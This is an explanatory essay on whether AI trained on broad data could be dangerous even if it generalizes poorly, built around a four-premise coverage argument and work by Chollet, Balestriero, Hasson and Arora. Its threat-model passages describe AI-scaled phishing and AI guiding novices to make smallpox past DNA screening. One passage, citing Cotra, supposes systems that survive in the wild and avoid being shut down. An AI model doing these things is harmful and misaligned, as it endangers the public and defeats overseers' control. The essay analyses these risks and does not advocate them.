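# Whether broad training data could make AI dangerous even if it handles new situations poorly

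## What is the argument that broad training data could be enough for danger?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from an enormous body of text and computer code. Researchers disagree about how well these models cope with situations unlike anything in that material. Sceptics think the models mostly recombine what people have already written, and that this will keep them well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn to do more or less anything a person can. The dispute is mostly about intelligence, but it also matters for safety. People have already written a great deal about hacking, fraud and manipulation, so a system that could only do what people have done before could still do those things.

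In a June 2024 podcast episode, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why it is so crucial that models handle anything outside their training distribution (roughly, the range of things they trained on). His guest was François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who was launching a prize for a set of small visual puzzles he had designed so that memorizing the internet wouldn't help. Chollet had just called language models a "big interpolative memory". Patel replied that models get to see everything, and that their training distribution contains so much that people struggle to tell whether a given example falls inside it. If everything falls inside it, he argued, the models can do everything that people can.

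Chollet gave two reasons. The space of possible tasks is infinite, so a model trained on millions of them has still seen "zero percent of the total space". And the world changes every day, so nobody can train a system in advance on everything it will meet. He added that many insects get along very well on behaviour fixed by their genes, without learning anything. If human surroundings had been as predictable as theirs, evolution would have written the right responses into our genome too. Instead, humans start out knowing very little and learn fast.

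Patel kept asking why a system that gets better at more and more things would not eventually count as intelligent. Chollet answered that skill is different from intelligence. A model with more solution templates can do more tasks, but he defines general intelligence as the ability to master any problem quickly from very little data. He makes the same point in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, with an example. Given near-infinite training data, even a method that just looks up the most similar past case could play a video game with superhuman skill, until someone slightly changed the rules.

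Patel then described a world in which companies record every remote worker's screen, train a model on the recordings and put all the workers out of a job. He asked whether that would still be memorization. Chollet said it would, and that with memorization "you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution". When Patel asked whether most jobs are like that, Chollet said "Potentially".

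That concession matters more for safety than anything else in the conversation. Chollet was defending a thesis about what intelligence is, and the thesis would hold even if a system without intelligence replaced every remote worker. But if memorization could replace an accountant, the question for safety is which criminal occupations also change little enough for it to replace the people in them.

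### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the token that really came next had probability *p*, the network takes a penalty of −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls toward 0. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection. Because the text includes chess commentaries and guides to breaking into web servers, training strengthens anything in the network that helps to predict the next token in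 them, even though nobody sets out to teach it chess or web security.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Engineers give the model a problem with a checkable result, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, which a grader then scores. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a simple version of the training to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The score becomes a training signal for every step of the attempt, so steps that led to good scores become more likely. Sutskever had also heard that all the companies now have teams that produce new practice environments. A company can therefore add to the data people happened to put online, wherever it wants the model to improve.

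After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, so everything it does must come from those parameters and the text it is given. This is why Chollet compares such models to databases.

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often each sort of thing turns up in it. Generalization is good performance on cases that were not among the examples. Interpolation is handling a new case by combining nearby training cases (the word also has a strict geometric meaning, but Patel and Chollet were not debating that one). Extrapolation is handling a case that no combination of nearby training cases determines. Out-of-distribution generalization is good performance on cases from a different source than the training data. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to acquire a skill.

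### Why a need for so much data suggests weak generalization

The amount of data a learner needs depends on how much it learns from each example, so poor sample efficiency is more than a problem of cost that more data and a bigger budget can solve. Suppose a skill involves a million distinct situations. If each example teaches the learner to handle a hundred of them, ten thousand well-chosen examples are enough. If each example teaches nothing beyond itself, the learner needs all million. Both learners end up with perfect scores on those situations, but the first has some chance of handling a situation outside the million, while the second has none.

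Sutskever told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem there is and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said the models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem ever written and then generate more. Chollet makes a similar comparison in his textbook, using the example of landing a rocket on the moon. A neural network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas people worked out some physics and needed only a few.

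The comparison with people may be a bit unfair because, as Sutskever himself pointed out, evolution has probably given humans a great deal of help with seeing and moving. A five-year-old already recognizes cars well enough to drive. He doesn't think this fully explains the gap, though, because people also learn mathematics and computer code reliably, and their distant ancestors needed neither. Chollet agreed with Patel that bigger models learn from fewer examples when new material resembles the old, because they have more reusable building blocks. The amount of data a model needs at the start of training therefore overstates what it needs later, at least for familiar kinds of material.

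It seems reasonable, though not conclusive, to infer weak generalization from heavy data use. But a model that generalizes weakly could still be dangerous. The student with 10,000 hours of practice is still one of the best competitive programmers alive, and if competitive programming were a weapon, that student would be dangerous despite having poor career prospects. Patel added that a pretrained model doesn't need to put in those 10,000 hours separately, because the practice is already somewhere in its training text.

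### The four premises

Coverage is how densely the training data samples the kinds of task a system will meet in use. The coverage argument is the claim that broad coverage alone could give a system dangerous competence, even if it generalizes weakly to new situations. Patel was asking about AGI in 2024 and did not spell out an argument about danger. To get from his question to danger takes four premises:

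1. Catastrophic harm breaks down into ordinary tasks.
2. The training data covers those tasks densely.
3. Coverage gives competence on new instances of them.
4. Joining them against a reacting world needs nothing further.

Phishing illustrates premise 1. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini points out that well-researched scam emails work much better than crude ones. Criminals mostly save them for rich targets, because someone has to spend hours or days studying each victim. A language model could look up everything the victim has posted, write the email and keep up a long conversation at a tiny fraction of the cost, and none of those steps takes much cleverness. Carlini expects attacks that do damage because they scale, without much intelligence behind them. His essay is a forecast, and even a great many thefts don't add up to a catastrophe, so it supports the part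 of the premise about ordinary tasks better than the part about catastrophic harm.

It isn't clear that Chollet's point about infinity threatens premise 2. A model can have seen zero percent of an infinite space and still have seen every task on an attacker's list, because the list is finite and may be quite short. The premise depends on how often those tasks appear in the data. Working exploit code and explanations of it are common on the web. Other tasks may hardly appear at all, because the people who know how to do them keep quiet or have never written down how they do it.

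Premise 3 requires only modest generalization. No two company networks are identical, so the system has to handle a case that is close to ones it has seen. Chollet accepts that models can do this, which he calls local generalization, but he also argues in the textbook that the patterns they store often work for some inputs and fail for others.

Chollet's point that the world keeps changing counts most against premise 4. Victims of an attack, for example, patch their software, reset their passwords and call the police. In his textbook, Chollet describes everything new as a recombination of a fairly small stock of familiar elements. This would help the coverage argument if models could recombine those elements at the moment of use, but he argues that classic deep-learning models can't. Someone who agrees with him could accept the other premises and reject premise 4.

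The coverage argument is that models could be dangerous even if they extrapolate badly. If they extrapolate well, the danger remains, but it no longer depends on the data being dense in the right places. The best systems may already extrapolate better than the argument supposes. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that OpenAI's o3 model showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on a successor to Chollet's puzzles that uses unfamiliar turn-based environments, though in a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and let it reuse earlier work.

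Anyone who is still reassured by AI's weak extrapolation has to say which premise fails, and for which harm. The argument needs all four premises, so if one fails for a particular harm, the argument doesn't apply to that harm but may still apply to others. It could easily apply to only one of phishing and smallpox.

### Help for an attacker, or action without one

Dangerous competence means the ability to carry out, or substantially help with, acts that could cause mass harm. Carrying out such acts is very different from helping with them, and *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, includes examples of both. Cotra imagines a trial in which an AI system could talk random high school students through making smallpox, helping them order DNA fragments and get around the supplier's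 identity checks. She also worries about systems that could survive in the wild, make money and avoid being shut down.

In the smallpox case, the system can rely on the student for the goal, the physical work and the persistence. When the instructions run out, the student can rephrase the question or find someone who knows. The argument here depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, dense coverage and competence on new instances. But a novice can't tell a wrong instruction from a right one, so the system's mistakes do more harm to the plan than they would if an expert were reading them.

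A system acting without any human behind it has to notice that a step has failed, work out why and change its plan, while the people trying to stop it do things it has not met before. In that case, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. Carlini's scammer is an intermediate case, since a person picks the aim and the model runs thousands of conversations that nobody is watching. Narayanan pointed out that agents tend to do well where errors do little harm to the operation, as they do here, since a scam that fails on 99 people out of 100 can still make money.

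### Who holds which position

Jeremy Howard, whose work in 2018 helped to create the modern language model, holds a view very close to Chollet's. In a March 2026 podcast interview, he discussed a C compiler (a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a machine can run) that Anthropic's Claude had written in another language, Rust, without access to any compiler's source code. Howard said that Claude was interpolating between existing compilers and existing Rust programs, since the most widely used compiler code appeared many times in its training data. Part of his evidence was that the new compiler reproduced a design choice that only one earlier compiler had made, and that its creator now regards as a mistake.

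Yet Howard, a sceptic, also said that the training distribution is so large, with so many ways to interpolate inside it, that nobody really knows the limits. He added that where the pretence of intelligence works, the difference between pretending and the real thing is unimportant. This is roughly premise 3. It also shows why calling something interpolation settles little about danger, since a compiler produced by interpolation can still work. Patel had complained to Chollet that whenever models do deal with novelty, "you just call it interpolation". Chollet answered that interpolation can't handle every kind of novelty, because otherwise language models would already be AGI.

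Chollet thinks these systems lack intelligence, but he also thinks, without contradiction, that people can do serious damage with them. Shivar's *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an earlier essay in which Chollet argued that the big worry for the near and medium term is how companies and governments will use AI, given how vulnerable the human mind is to simple patterns of manipulation.

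Companies can easily collect training data from games, simulated environments and their own internal use of AI. For Cotra, the crux is how well skill from those sources carries over to messy real tasks such as booking flights, or to the survival skills in her threat models. If it carries over well, a system could become dangerous with little direct coverage of the dangerous tasks. Narayanan doubts that it will. He thinks systems will often have to learn the awkward cases inside real organizations doing real work, which is slow, though he accepted that significant generalization from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. If he is right, some of the coverage that premise 2 needs isn't on the web and will build up only gradually.

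Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, came to worry about AI by a different route. His spring 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* called the models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI and warned of "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that power often matters more than intelligence and tends to depend on access, so a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Part of his worry runs opposite to the coverage argument, because it concerns systems that do harm by failing. His concern about criminals and terrorists using language models for fraud and propaganda fits premise 1 much better. A few months later he told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not personally that concerned about extinction, "at least for now".

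## When does a task count as covered by the training data?

Patel and Chollet never settled what it means for a task to fall "inside" a model's training distribution. Researchers use at least four definitions. Under one, the routine emails a model writes all day are unlike anything in its training data, while under another, almost any text a person could type counts as covered. The choice matters for premise 2 (dense coverage) and premise 3 (competence on new instances), because a careless one can make either premise true or false without any evidence about AI.

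### Inside the convex hull

The most exact definition is geometric. Each training item can be written as a list of *d* numbers, which makes it a point in *d*-dimensional space. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. A new point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Under this definition, a model interpolates when the new case lies in the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

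*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. Ruis (2021), in a blog post of the same title, illustrates why. If the data fill the middle third of a square in each direction, a random point in the square has a 1 in 9 chance of landing among them. In a cube the chance is 1 in 27, and in ten dimensions it is 1 in 59,049.

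Balestriero and colleagues also state a theorem about *N* points picked uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that one more point picked the same way lands in the hull of the others tends to 1 if *N* is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if *N* is smaller. A training corpus of 30 trillion items would exceed this threshold at *d* = 100, where it is about 11 trillion. At *d* = 200 the threshold is about 6.3 × 10²⁷, some 2 × 10¹⁴ times the size of the corpus.

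The theorem is wrong as stated, and the error makes interpolation look far easier than it is. The cited 1988 result concerns how many points one can pick before any of them lands inside the hull of the rest, which is around 2^(d/2). At that stage nearly all the other points are still outside the hull of the rest, so the next one will very probably be outside too.

*A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the correct threshold for a new point and credits it to Pivovarov. The chance that a random new point lands in the hull equals the average share of the ball that the hull fills. It stays close to zero until *N* reaches roughly d^(d/2), then approaches 1. At *d* = 100, that means about 10¹⁰⁰ points rather than 10¹³. The imaginary corpus of 30 trillion items would be enough only up to about 20 dimensions.

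Balestriero and colleagues' own simulations don't fit their formula either. They used points from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and Ruis reads off their chart that in seven dimensions, a new point has even odds of landing inside when there are about 250 points. The formula gives fewer than two points, which couldn't enclose anything. This wouldn't refute a theorem about very large *d*, but it suggests the formula can be badly misleading.

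Neither threshold applies directly to language models. Both describe what happens in the limit as *d* grows, so the figure of 20 dimensions is rough. The tokens of a text are also not independent random points in a ball, because each word depends on the words before it. The arithmetic only illustrates how fast the amount of data needed grows with the number of dimensions. The correct theorem supports Balestriero and colleagues on this point even more strongly than the one they printed.

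They also tested real data. For three standard image collections, they measured what share of the test images lay in the hull of the training images, using only some of the pixels at a time. The share fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and became negligible long before they reached the full image. One objection is that test images might lie inside the hull once a neural network has turned the images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the features it has learned to detect.

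So they repeated the test with embeddings from a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Each embedding had 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The share of ImageNet's test images that lay in the hull was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. For CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny colour photographs, it was 92%, 21% and 0%. The full embedding has about 17 times as many numbers as the largest of these selections.

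Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current models almost always extrapolate, and that since some of them outperform people, extrapolation can't be a sign of poor performance. According to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, LeCun considers it "specious" to say neural networks interpolate at all.

If a task had to lie in the hull to count as covered, premise 2 would be false for nearly every task, however common. Even a scam email that differs by a few words from a thousand emails in the corpus would count as uncovered. This isn't reassuring, because models would still write the email well. AI extrapolates all the time in this geometric sense, so anyone who says AI is safe because it can't extrapolate must mean something else by the word.

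### Near the data, but outside the hull

In Chollet's account, real data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside the much larger space of all possible combinations of pixels or letters. A network learns the shape of this surface and handles a new case by moving along it from nearby cases. Manning, the publisher of his textbook, summarizes the chapter's lesson as generalization by interpolating over "well‑sampled, well‑structured data manifolds."

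A new point can lie outside the hull of the training data and still be very close to it. Suppose a million training points are spaced evenly around a circle, and a new point falls on the circle halfway between two neighbours. The new point is outside the hull, because the hull's edge runs straight between the neighbours while the circle curves outward. This would be true for any finite number of training points. But with a million, the new point is outside by only about five trillionths of the circle's radius, and any method that follows the curve would handle it easily.

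Balestriero and colleagues had considered data like this in a simulation with points on a one-dimensional curve. The number of points needed to keep new points in the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They are right about the hull, but Chollet's claim is about how close together the data points are along the curve, which the hull doesn't measure.

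A new case can lie outside the hull and still be closely related to the training data. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lay outside the hull of its training set. The CIFAR-10 test images were still outside when each image was represented by the 64 numbers that a trained network computes just before its final answer. But the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away from the hull. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances grew by orders of magnitude.

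Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope. A model that learned to recognize shoes may do well on unfamiliar shoes, but nobody expects it to find tumours in a liver scan. Pixel distances don't mark the boundary reliably, because moving a cat across a photograph changes many pixels even though the photograph still shows the same cat.

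Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, analysed 109 public data sets and thought the hull was still a helpful guide, because in most practical cases points outside it are harder to predict. They also noted that it can mislead, since a point just outside the hull but close to many training points may be easier to predict than a point inside it where the data are sparse. And once the data have more dimensions than items, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, so the test is no longer useful.

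For premise 3, the number of training cases near the new one matters more than which side of the boundary the new case falls on. But "near" also needs a definition, and distances between pixels or strings of letters don't provide one.

### Interpolation as an exact fit

Statisticians also say that a model "interpolates" if it fits every training case with no error. This sense of the word doesn't depend on where a new case lies. Shalizi (2024), in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*, discusses why such a model can still do well on new cases, which he found "very weird, even disturbing".

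The simplest example is the method in Chollet's textbook that looks up the most similar past case. It gets every training case right, because the most similar past case is the case itself, but it also memorizes the noise in the data. Shalizi calculates how much error this adds. Suppose each recorded answer is the true answer plus random noise with variance σ². Someone who knew the true answers would have an expected squared error of σ² on a fresh measurement, because of the new noise. A model that reproduces the old data exactly would have an expected squared error of 2σ² if tested at the same points, because it adds the old noise to the new. Between those points, the error depends on the model, and some exact fits do much better than others.

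Shalizi also points to a theorem by Cover and Hart. Under some smoothness assumptions, as the data grow without limit, the error of the lookup method is at most twice that of the best possible rule. This is probably the clearest theoretical support for premise 3, because the lookup method has no understanding and relies only on dense enough data. But getting close to that limit can take an impossible amount of data, especially in many dimensions.

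The two technical senses are independent, since a model that fits its training data exactly can still be given a case far outside the hull, and one that makes mistakes on its training data can be given a case well inside the hull. Language models mostly don't fit their pretraining text exactly, because the same sentence can continue in many ways and no one could predict each continuation with certainty. When Chollet called them interpolative, he meant that they combine nearby cases, which is a looser sense than either technical one.

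### From the same source, or with some chance of appearing

Cover and Hart's theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and many researchers define coverage this way too. Engineers commonly shuffle a dataset, train on part of it and test on the rest, so the training and test cases come from the same source.

That works well for testing, but it doesn't fit the coverage argument. An attacker chooses a target deliberately, so what a model faces on a particular company's network this month isn't a random sample of web pages. The date is later, the mix of tasks is different and the software has changed. Strictly speaking, nearly every real use of a model is out of distribution, including the harmless ones. Premise 2 would again be false, because models plainly cope with many of these differences, and this would be no more reassuring than before.

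The definition does help explain why premise 2 requires dense coverage. Suppose that writing exploit code makes up 1% of a source, and that a model makes mistakes on 0.1% of all cases from that source. Even if every mistake fell on exploit code, the model would get at most 10% of those cases wrong. If exploit code made up only 0.01% of the source, the model could fail on every exploit and still have the same overall error rate. In general, if the average error is *e* and a kind of task makes up a share *q* of the source, the error on that kind of task can be as high as *e*/*q* (or 100%, if that is lower). A model may do far better than this worst case, but a low average error doesn't rule out frequent mistakes on a rare task.

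A looser definition counts a task as covered if it had any chance of appearing in the data, meaning that it lies within the support of the distribution. By this standard, changing the mix of tasks doesn't change which ones are covered. A source with 1% exploit code and a test made up entirely of exploit code are different distributions, but every item in the test could have come from the source.

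This definition is far too broad, because people can type almost anything. Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents. If each document has a one in a billion chance of being of a certain kind, the corpus will contain about ten of that kind. If the chance is one in 10¹⁵, the corpus has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing even one. Both kinds lie within the support, but a model could learn only the first from the corpus. Correct instructions for a weapon that nobody has written about would also count as covered, since somebody might have posted them.

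Patel argues that models could do everything if everything fell inside the training distribution. This argument works only if "inside" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means having some chance of appearing, nearly everything may well fall inside, but competence doesn't follow. Competence follows only if the corpus contains something the model can use, and by that meaning it is much less obvious that everything falls inside.

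### Something in training that suffices

That leaves a functional definition, under which a new task is covered if learning to solve something in the training data is enough to solve the new task. The simplest case is a semantic duplicate, a training item that is worded differently from the test item but teaches everything needed to solve it. Researchers have measured the effect of such duplicates experimentally. Under this definition, differences in wording, pixels and dates do not matter unless they change what a solver needs to know.

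Some websites pass whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. This is an old mistake, and the web contains many explanations of it. A new site with the same flaw has its own page names and database, so no document in the corpus matches it exactly. It may well lie outside the convex hull of the training data, and it was built after that data was collected. These differences don't protect the site if an explanation written years ago is enough to break in.

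The coverage argument needs this definition and a count of such items. But what "suffices" depends on the learner. One good explanation may be enough for a clever student, while a pure lookup method can use only an exact match. If a task counts as covered whenever a particular model has learned it, then premise 3 is true by definition, because the model can't fail a covered task. Patel complained to Chollet about the same trick, since no success could count against the theory of a sceptic who relabels every success as coverage after the fact.

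What counts as covered should be decided before looking at the model's results, and the standard should be what people can do rather than what the model can do. For example, a task could count as covered by a training item if a competent person who had studied that item could solve the task by changing only details, such as names, addresses and version numbers. Premise 2 is then the claim that the corpus holds many such items for each task an attacker needs, and premise 3 is the claim that models succeed when such items are plentiful. Either could be false. A corpus of trillions of words may contain nothing useful about a laboratory technique that people learn only by watching each other, and a model that has seen a thousand worked examples of a software flaw may still fail on the next one.

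It will sometimes be hard to judge whether a task is covered. If one document explains half of a task and another explains the rest, a person might combine them easily, but Chollet doubts that a model can. It seems best to treat each half as covered and the whole as uncovered, because calling the whole task covered would assume that the model can combine the halves. If it has to do so while opponents react, the difficulty falls under premise 4.

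### Why outsiders can seldom check

The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't test any of the four definitions directly. They would need every training item, and the numbers the network uses to represent it, to compute a hull. They would need to know how the company selected, filtered and repeated its data, and which private practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, to say whether two cases come from the same source. Even the company can't determine the support, because a finite corpus can't show whether something absent from it had no chance of appearing or only a small one.

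Functional coverage is easier to investigate in principle, since a single training item may be enough to establish it. An outsider can search the public web for such an item, and finding one makes coverage likely, though the company may have left that page out. Finding nothing is only weak evidence against coverage, because the company may have bought private data or written its own, and a search for matching words will miss an item that teaches the same thing in different words. A few open models come with their full training text, so outsiders can see what was included, but they still have to search an enormous collection for items that may look nothing like the test.

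So outsiders mostly rely on indirect signs, such as the design choice that Howard traced from Claude's compiler to a single earlier one. A more systematic method is to test models on problems that appeared after their training ended. This rules out an exact copy in the training data, but not functional coverage. A security flaw discovered last week may come from a type of mistake that is decades old and has thousands of worked examples online. A model that exploits the flaw may have used those examples or may have worked out something they don't contain. The harm to the victim is the same either way, but anyone predicting which other flaws the model can exploit would need to know whether it went beyond the examples.

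## How can a model do things that appear nowhere in its training data?

Premise 3 (coverage gives competence on new instances) implies that models will often succeed on cases their training data can't contain, such as a security flaw discovered after training. They might do this in three ways. If the data is dense enough, the new case will closely resemble old ones. If it isn't, the model may still combine skills it learned from separate examples. And training on a very wide range of tasks sometimes leads a model to a general method that also works outside that range.

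### Seeing enough of the world

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, make the boldest case for density. They think a brain mostly adjusts an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of experiences, then deals with each new case by interpolating between old ones. They call this direct fit, and they think artificial neural networks do it too. Many psychologists believe instead that the brain must work out simple rules about the world, because it sees too little to manage on examples alone.

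Hasson and colleagues argue that a flexible model with enough data doesn't need a simple formula for the pattern behind the data. Statistics textbooks warn that a model with too many parameters, fitted to a few noisy points from a curve, may pass through every point and swing wildly in between. A simple formula of the right shape will predict much better, even far from the data. Hasson and colleagues accept this warning for small data sets, but they argue that a formula works far from the data only if the world still follows it there.

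They illustrated both points with a small network of about 180,600 adjustable weights. It trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, all between −5 and 5, and then had to predict the curve from −15 to 15. The network predicted new points as well as the sine formula did inside the training range, but failed outside it. With a single input, the training range is also the convex hull of the training points, so predicting inside it is interpolation in the strict geometric sense as well.

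Then they changed the curve so that it was still a sine wave between −5 and 5 but followed an arbitrary, randomly generated path beyond that. Extending the sine formula from the middle would now give wrong predictions for two thirds of the range. They trained the same network again, this time on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it predicted new points accurately throughout.

Computer security is probably more like the second curve than the first. There is no formula for working out which default passwords a company forgot to change, but a system trained on examples of many badly configured networks may still be able to guess them.

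Hasson and colleagues' main real example is FaceNet, a face recognition system trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It can match photographs of people it never trained on, and it scores between 95% and 99% on common tests. They argue that the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if it had seen only Western ones. People have a similar weakness with faces from groups they rarely meet.

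Dense sampling isn't enough by itself. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on photographs with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". The network memorized almost every label but learned nothing that helped with new photographs. With the correct labels, the same network handled new photographs well. Direct fit therefore needs a world with a stable structure, as well as data that samples it densely and widely. The other three conditions on their list concern the network, which needs enough parameters, a sensible training goal and some restraint on overfitting. They point out that recognizing faces would be much harder if people swapped facial features from time to time. Defenders of computer networks do change their systems, often on purpose, so direct fit supports premise 3 much better than premise 4.

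Chomsky and his followers had already argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar from examples, so part of it must be innate. Developmental psychologists and Gary Marcus have made similar claims about other basic knowledge. Hasson and colleagues reply that the input is richer than it looks, since a child hears several million words a year and sees everyday objects from thousands of angles. They also think evolution works by direct fit, because it shaped wings and gills without understanding flight or breathing.

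Hasson and colleagues concede more to critics such as Brenden Lake, who had argued that neural networks generalize badly from one context to another. They agree that networks "fail miserably" at this, and they accept that people can discover explicit rules and use them in completely new situations, which seemed out of reach for direct-fit models. They suspect that this ability somehow grows out of interpolation, but they leave open how. They were writing in 2020, and their example of a language model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

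More basically, nobody could literally sample faces densely. Hasson and colleagues think that faces vary in more than 100 dimensions. Suppose there are exactly 100, and each has only two settings, such as a wide or a narrow jaw. Eight million people are too few to show every combination of even 23 dimensions, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million. If the dimensions varied independently, even the closest of the 8 million faces would typically differ from a new one in about 25 of the 100.

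Real facial features are correlated to some extent, so the true gap is smaller, but FaceNet still seems unlikely to work only by finding near neighbours. Presumably it has learned how jaws vary and how noses vary without needing to see every jaw with every nose, which is already a kind of recombination.

### Combining skills that never met in the data

Recombination means using known skills together in a combination the training data did not contain. A simple count suggests that models must do this. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and a piece of writing may need several at once. These skills form about 41.4 billion sets of four and 8.25 trillion sets of five. If each document showed one set, a corpus of 30 billion documents could cover at most 72% of the sets of four and 0.4% of the sets of five. A model that succeeds on randomly chosen sets of five must then be combining skills in ways that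 were absent from its training data.

This arithmetic has a weak point, which is its assumption that each document shows only one set of skills. A document that uses ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 30 billion such documents could in principle contain up to 92% of all sets of five. But they could contain at most 0.5% of the sets of six, and if there were 10,000 skills rather than 1,000, they would contain less than 0.001% of the sets of five. The conclusion therefore holds, although it may require larger sets or a longer list of skills than in the simple version. Real documents also tend to reuse the same common skills, which leaves out many of the rarer combinations.

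*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of counting into a test. An evaluator starts with a list of skills, repeatedly picks a few at random and asks a chatbot to write a text that combines them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did reasonably well with five skills. Based on their calculations, Yu and colleagues described this as "suggestive of going beyond 'stochastic parrot' behavior". "Stochastic parrot" refers to the view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text.

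"Suggestive" seems about right, because a text can show five skills side by side without any of them depending on the others, whereas each step in a burglary or a hack usually has to work with the result of the previous one. Some combinations are also harder than others. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), which uses the same test, notes that two rhetorical skills, or two logical ones, might be easier to combine than one of each. A model could therefore have a good average score and still fail on the harder combinations.

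Why would practice at predicting the next word teach a model to combine skills that nobody showed it together? Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer an answer that involves no claims about what happens inside the network. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's average prediction penalty to its size and the amount of training data. For one well-known family of models, the penalty per token is

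L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 never goes away, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The rest is the excess penalty, and Arora and Goyal assume that it closely tracks the model's real misunderstandings. In their example, councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that can't decide between the two groups pays an avoidable penalty of log 2. Making both the model and its training data ten times larger cuts the excess roughly in half.

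Next, they suppose that each text needs *k* skills, picked at random from a long list. The model gets a text right if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it. Its competence on a skill is the share it gets right of the texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is the share it gets right of the texts that need both. A mistake counts against every skill in the text, even those the model used correctly, so these estimates understate its competence.

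Suppose the model gets 5% of texts wrong. All the errors could in theory fall on a few skills, and the model would be hopeless at those. But every text also needs several other random skills, so a small number of bad texts can't ruin many skills at once. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of the skills will each fail in at most a share βθ of their texts whenever

H(θ) < *k*θ · D(βα, α).

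Here θ is the share of all texts that the model gets wrong. H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) reflects the number of ways to choose which texts the model gets wrong. D(*x*, α) = *x* log(*x*/α) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − α)) reflects how unlikely it is that a share *x* of the skills in those texts would come from one small group. If each text needs eight skills and the model gets 5% of texts wrong, at least 80% of skills each fail in at most about 16.5% of the texts that need them.

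The proof then treats a pair of skills as a single, more complicated skill. It joins texts at random, two at a time. A joined text counts as wrong if either half is wrong, so the error rate on joined texts is at most double the rate on single texts. Each joined text uses sixteen random skills, which make eight random pairs. If the model's error rate halves, the doubling cancels out, and the model has the same guarantee for pairs that it previously had for single skills. One tenfold increase in scale therefore brings pairs to the level single skills had reached, a second does the same for sets of four, and a third for sets of eight.

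Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at most of them after training on 10 billion tokens. After 10 trillion tokens, a larger model would be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such combinations. Even if the 10 trillion tokens made up 10 billion documents that each used 100 different skills, the documents would contain fewer than one in a million of these combinations.

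Some of this generalization is built into the assumptions. The scaling laws describe performance on fresh text from the same source as the training data. If skills mix at random, almost every fresh text needs a combination of skills the model has never seen, so a model that keeps improving on fresh text must be getting better at new combinations. The mathematics also shows that the remaining errors can't be concentrated on a large share of the skills.

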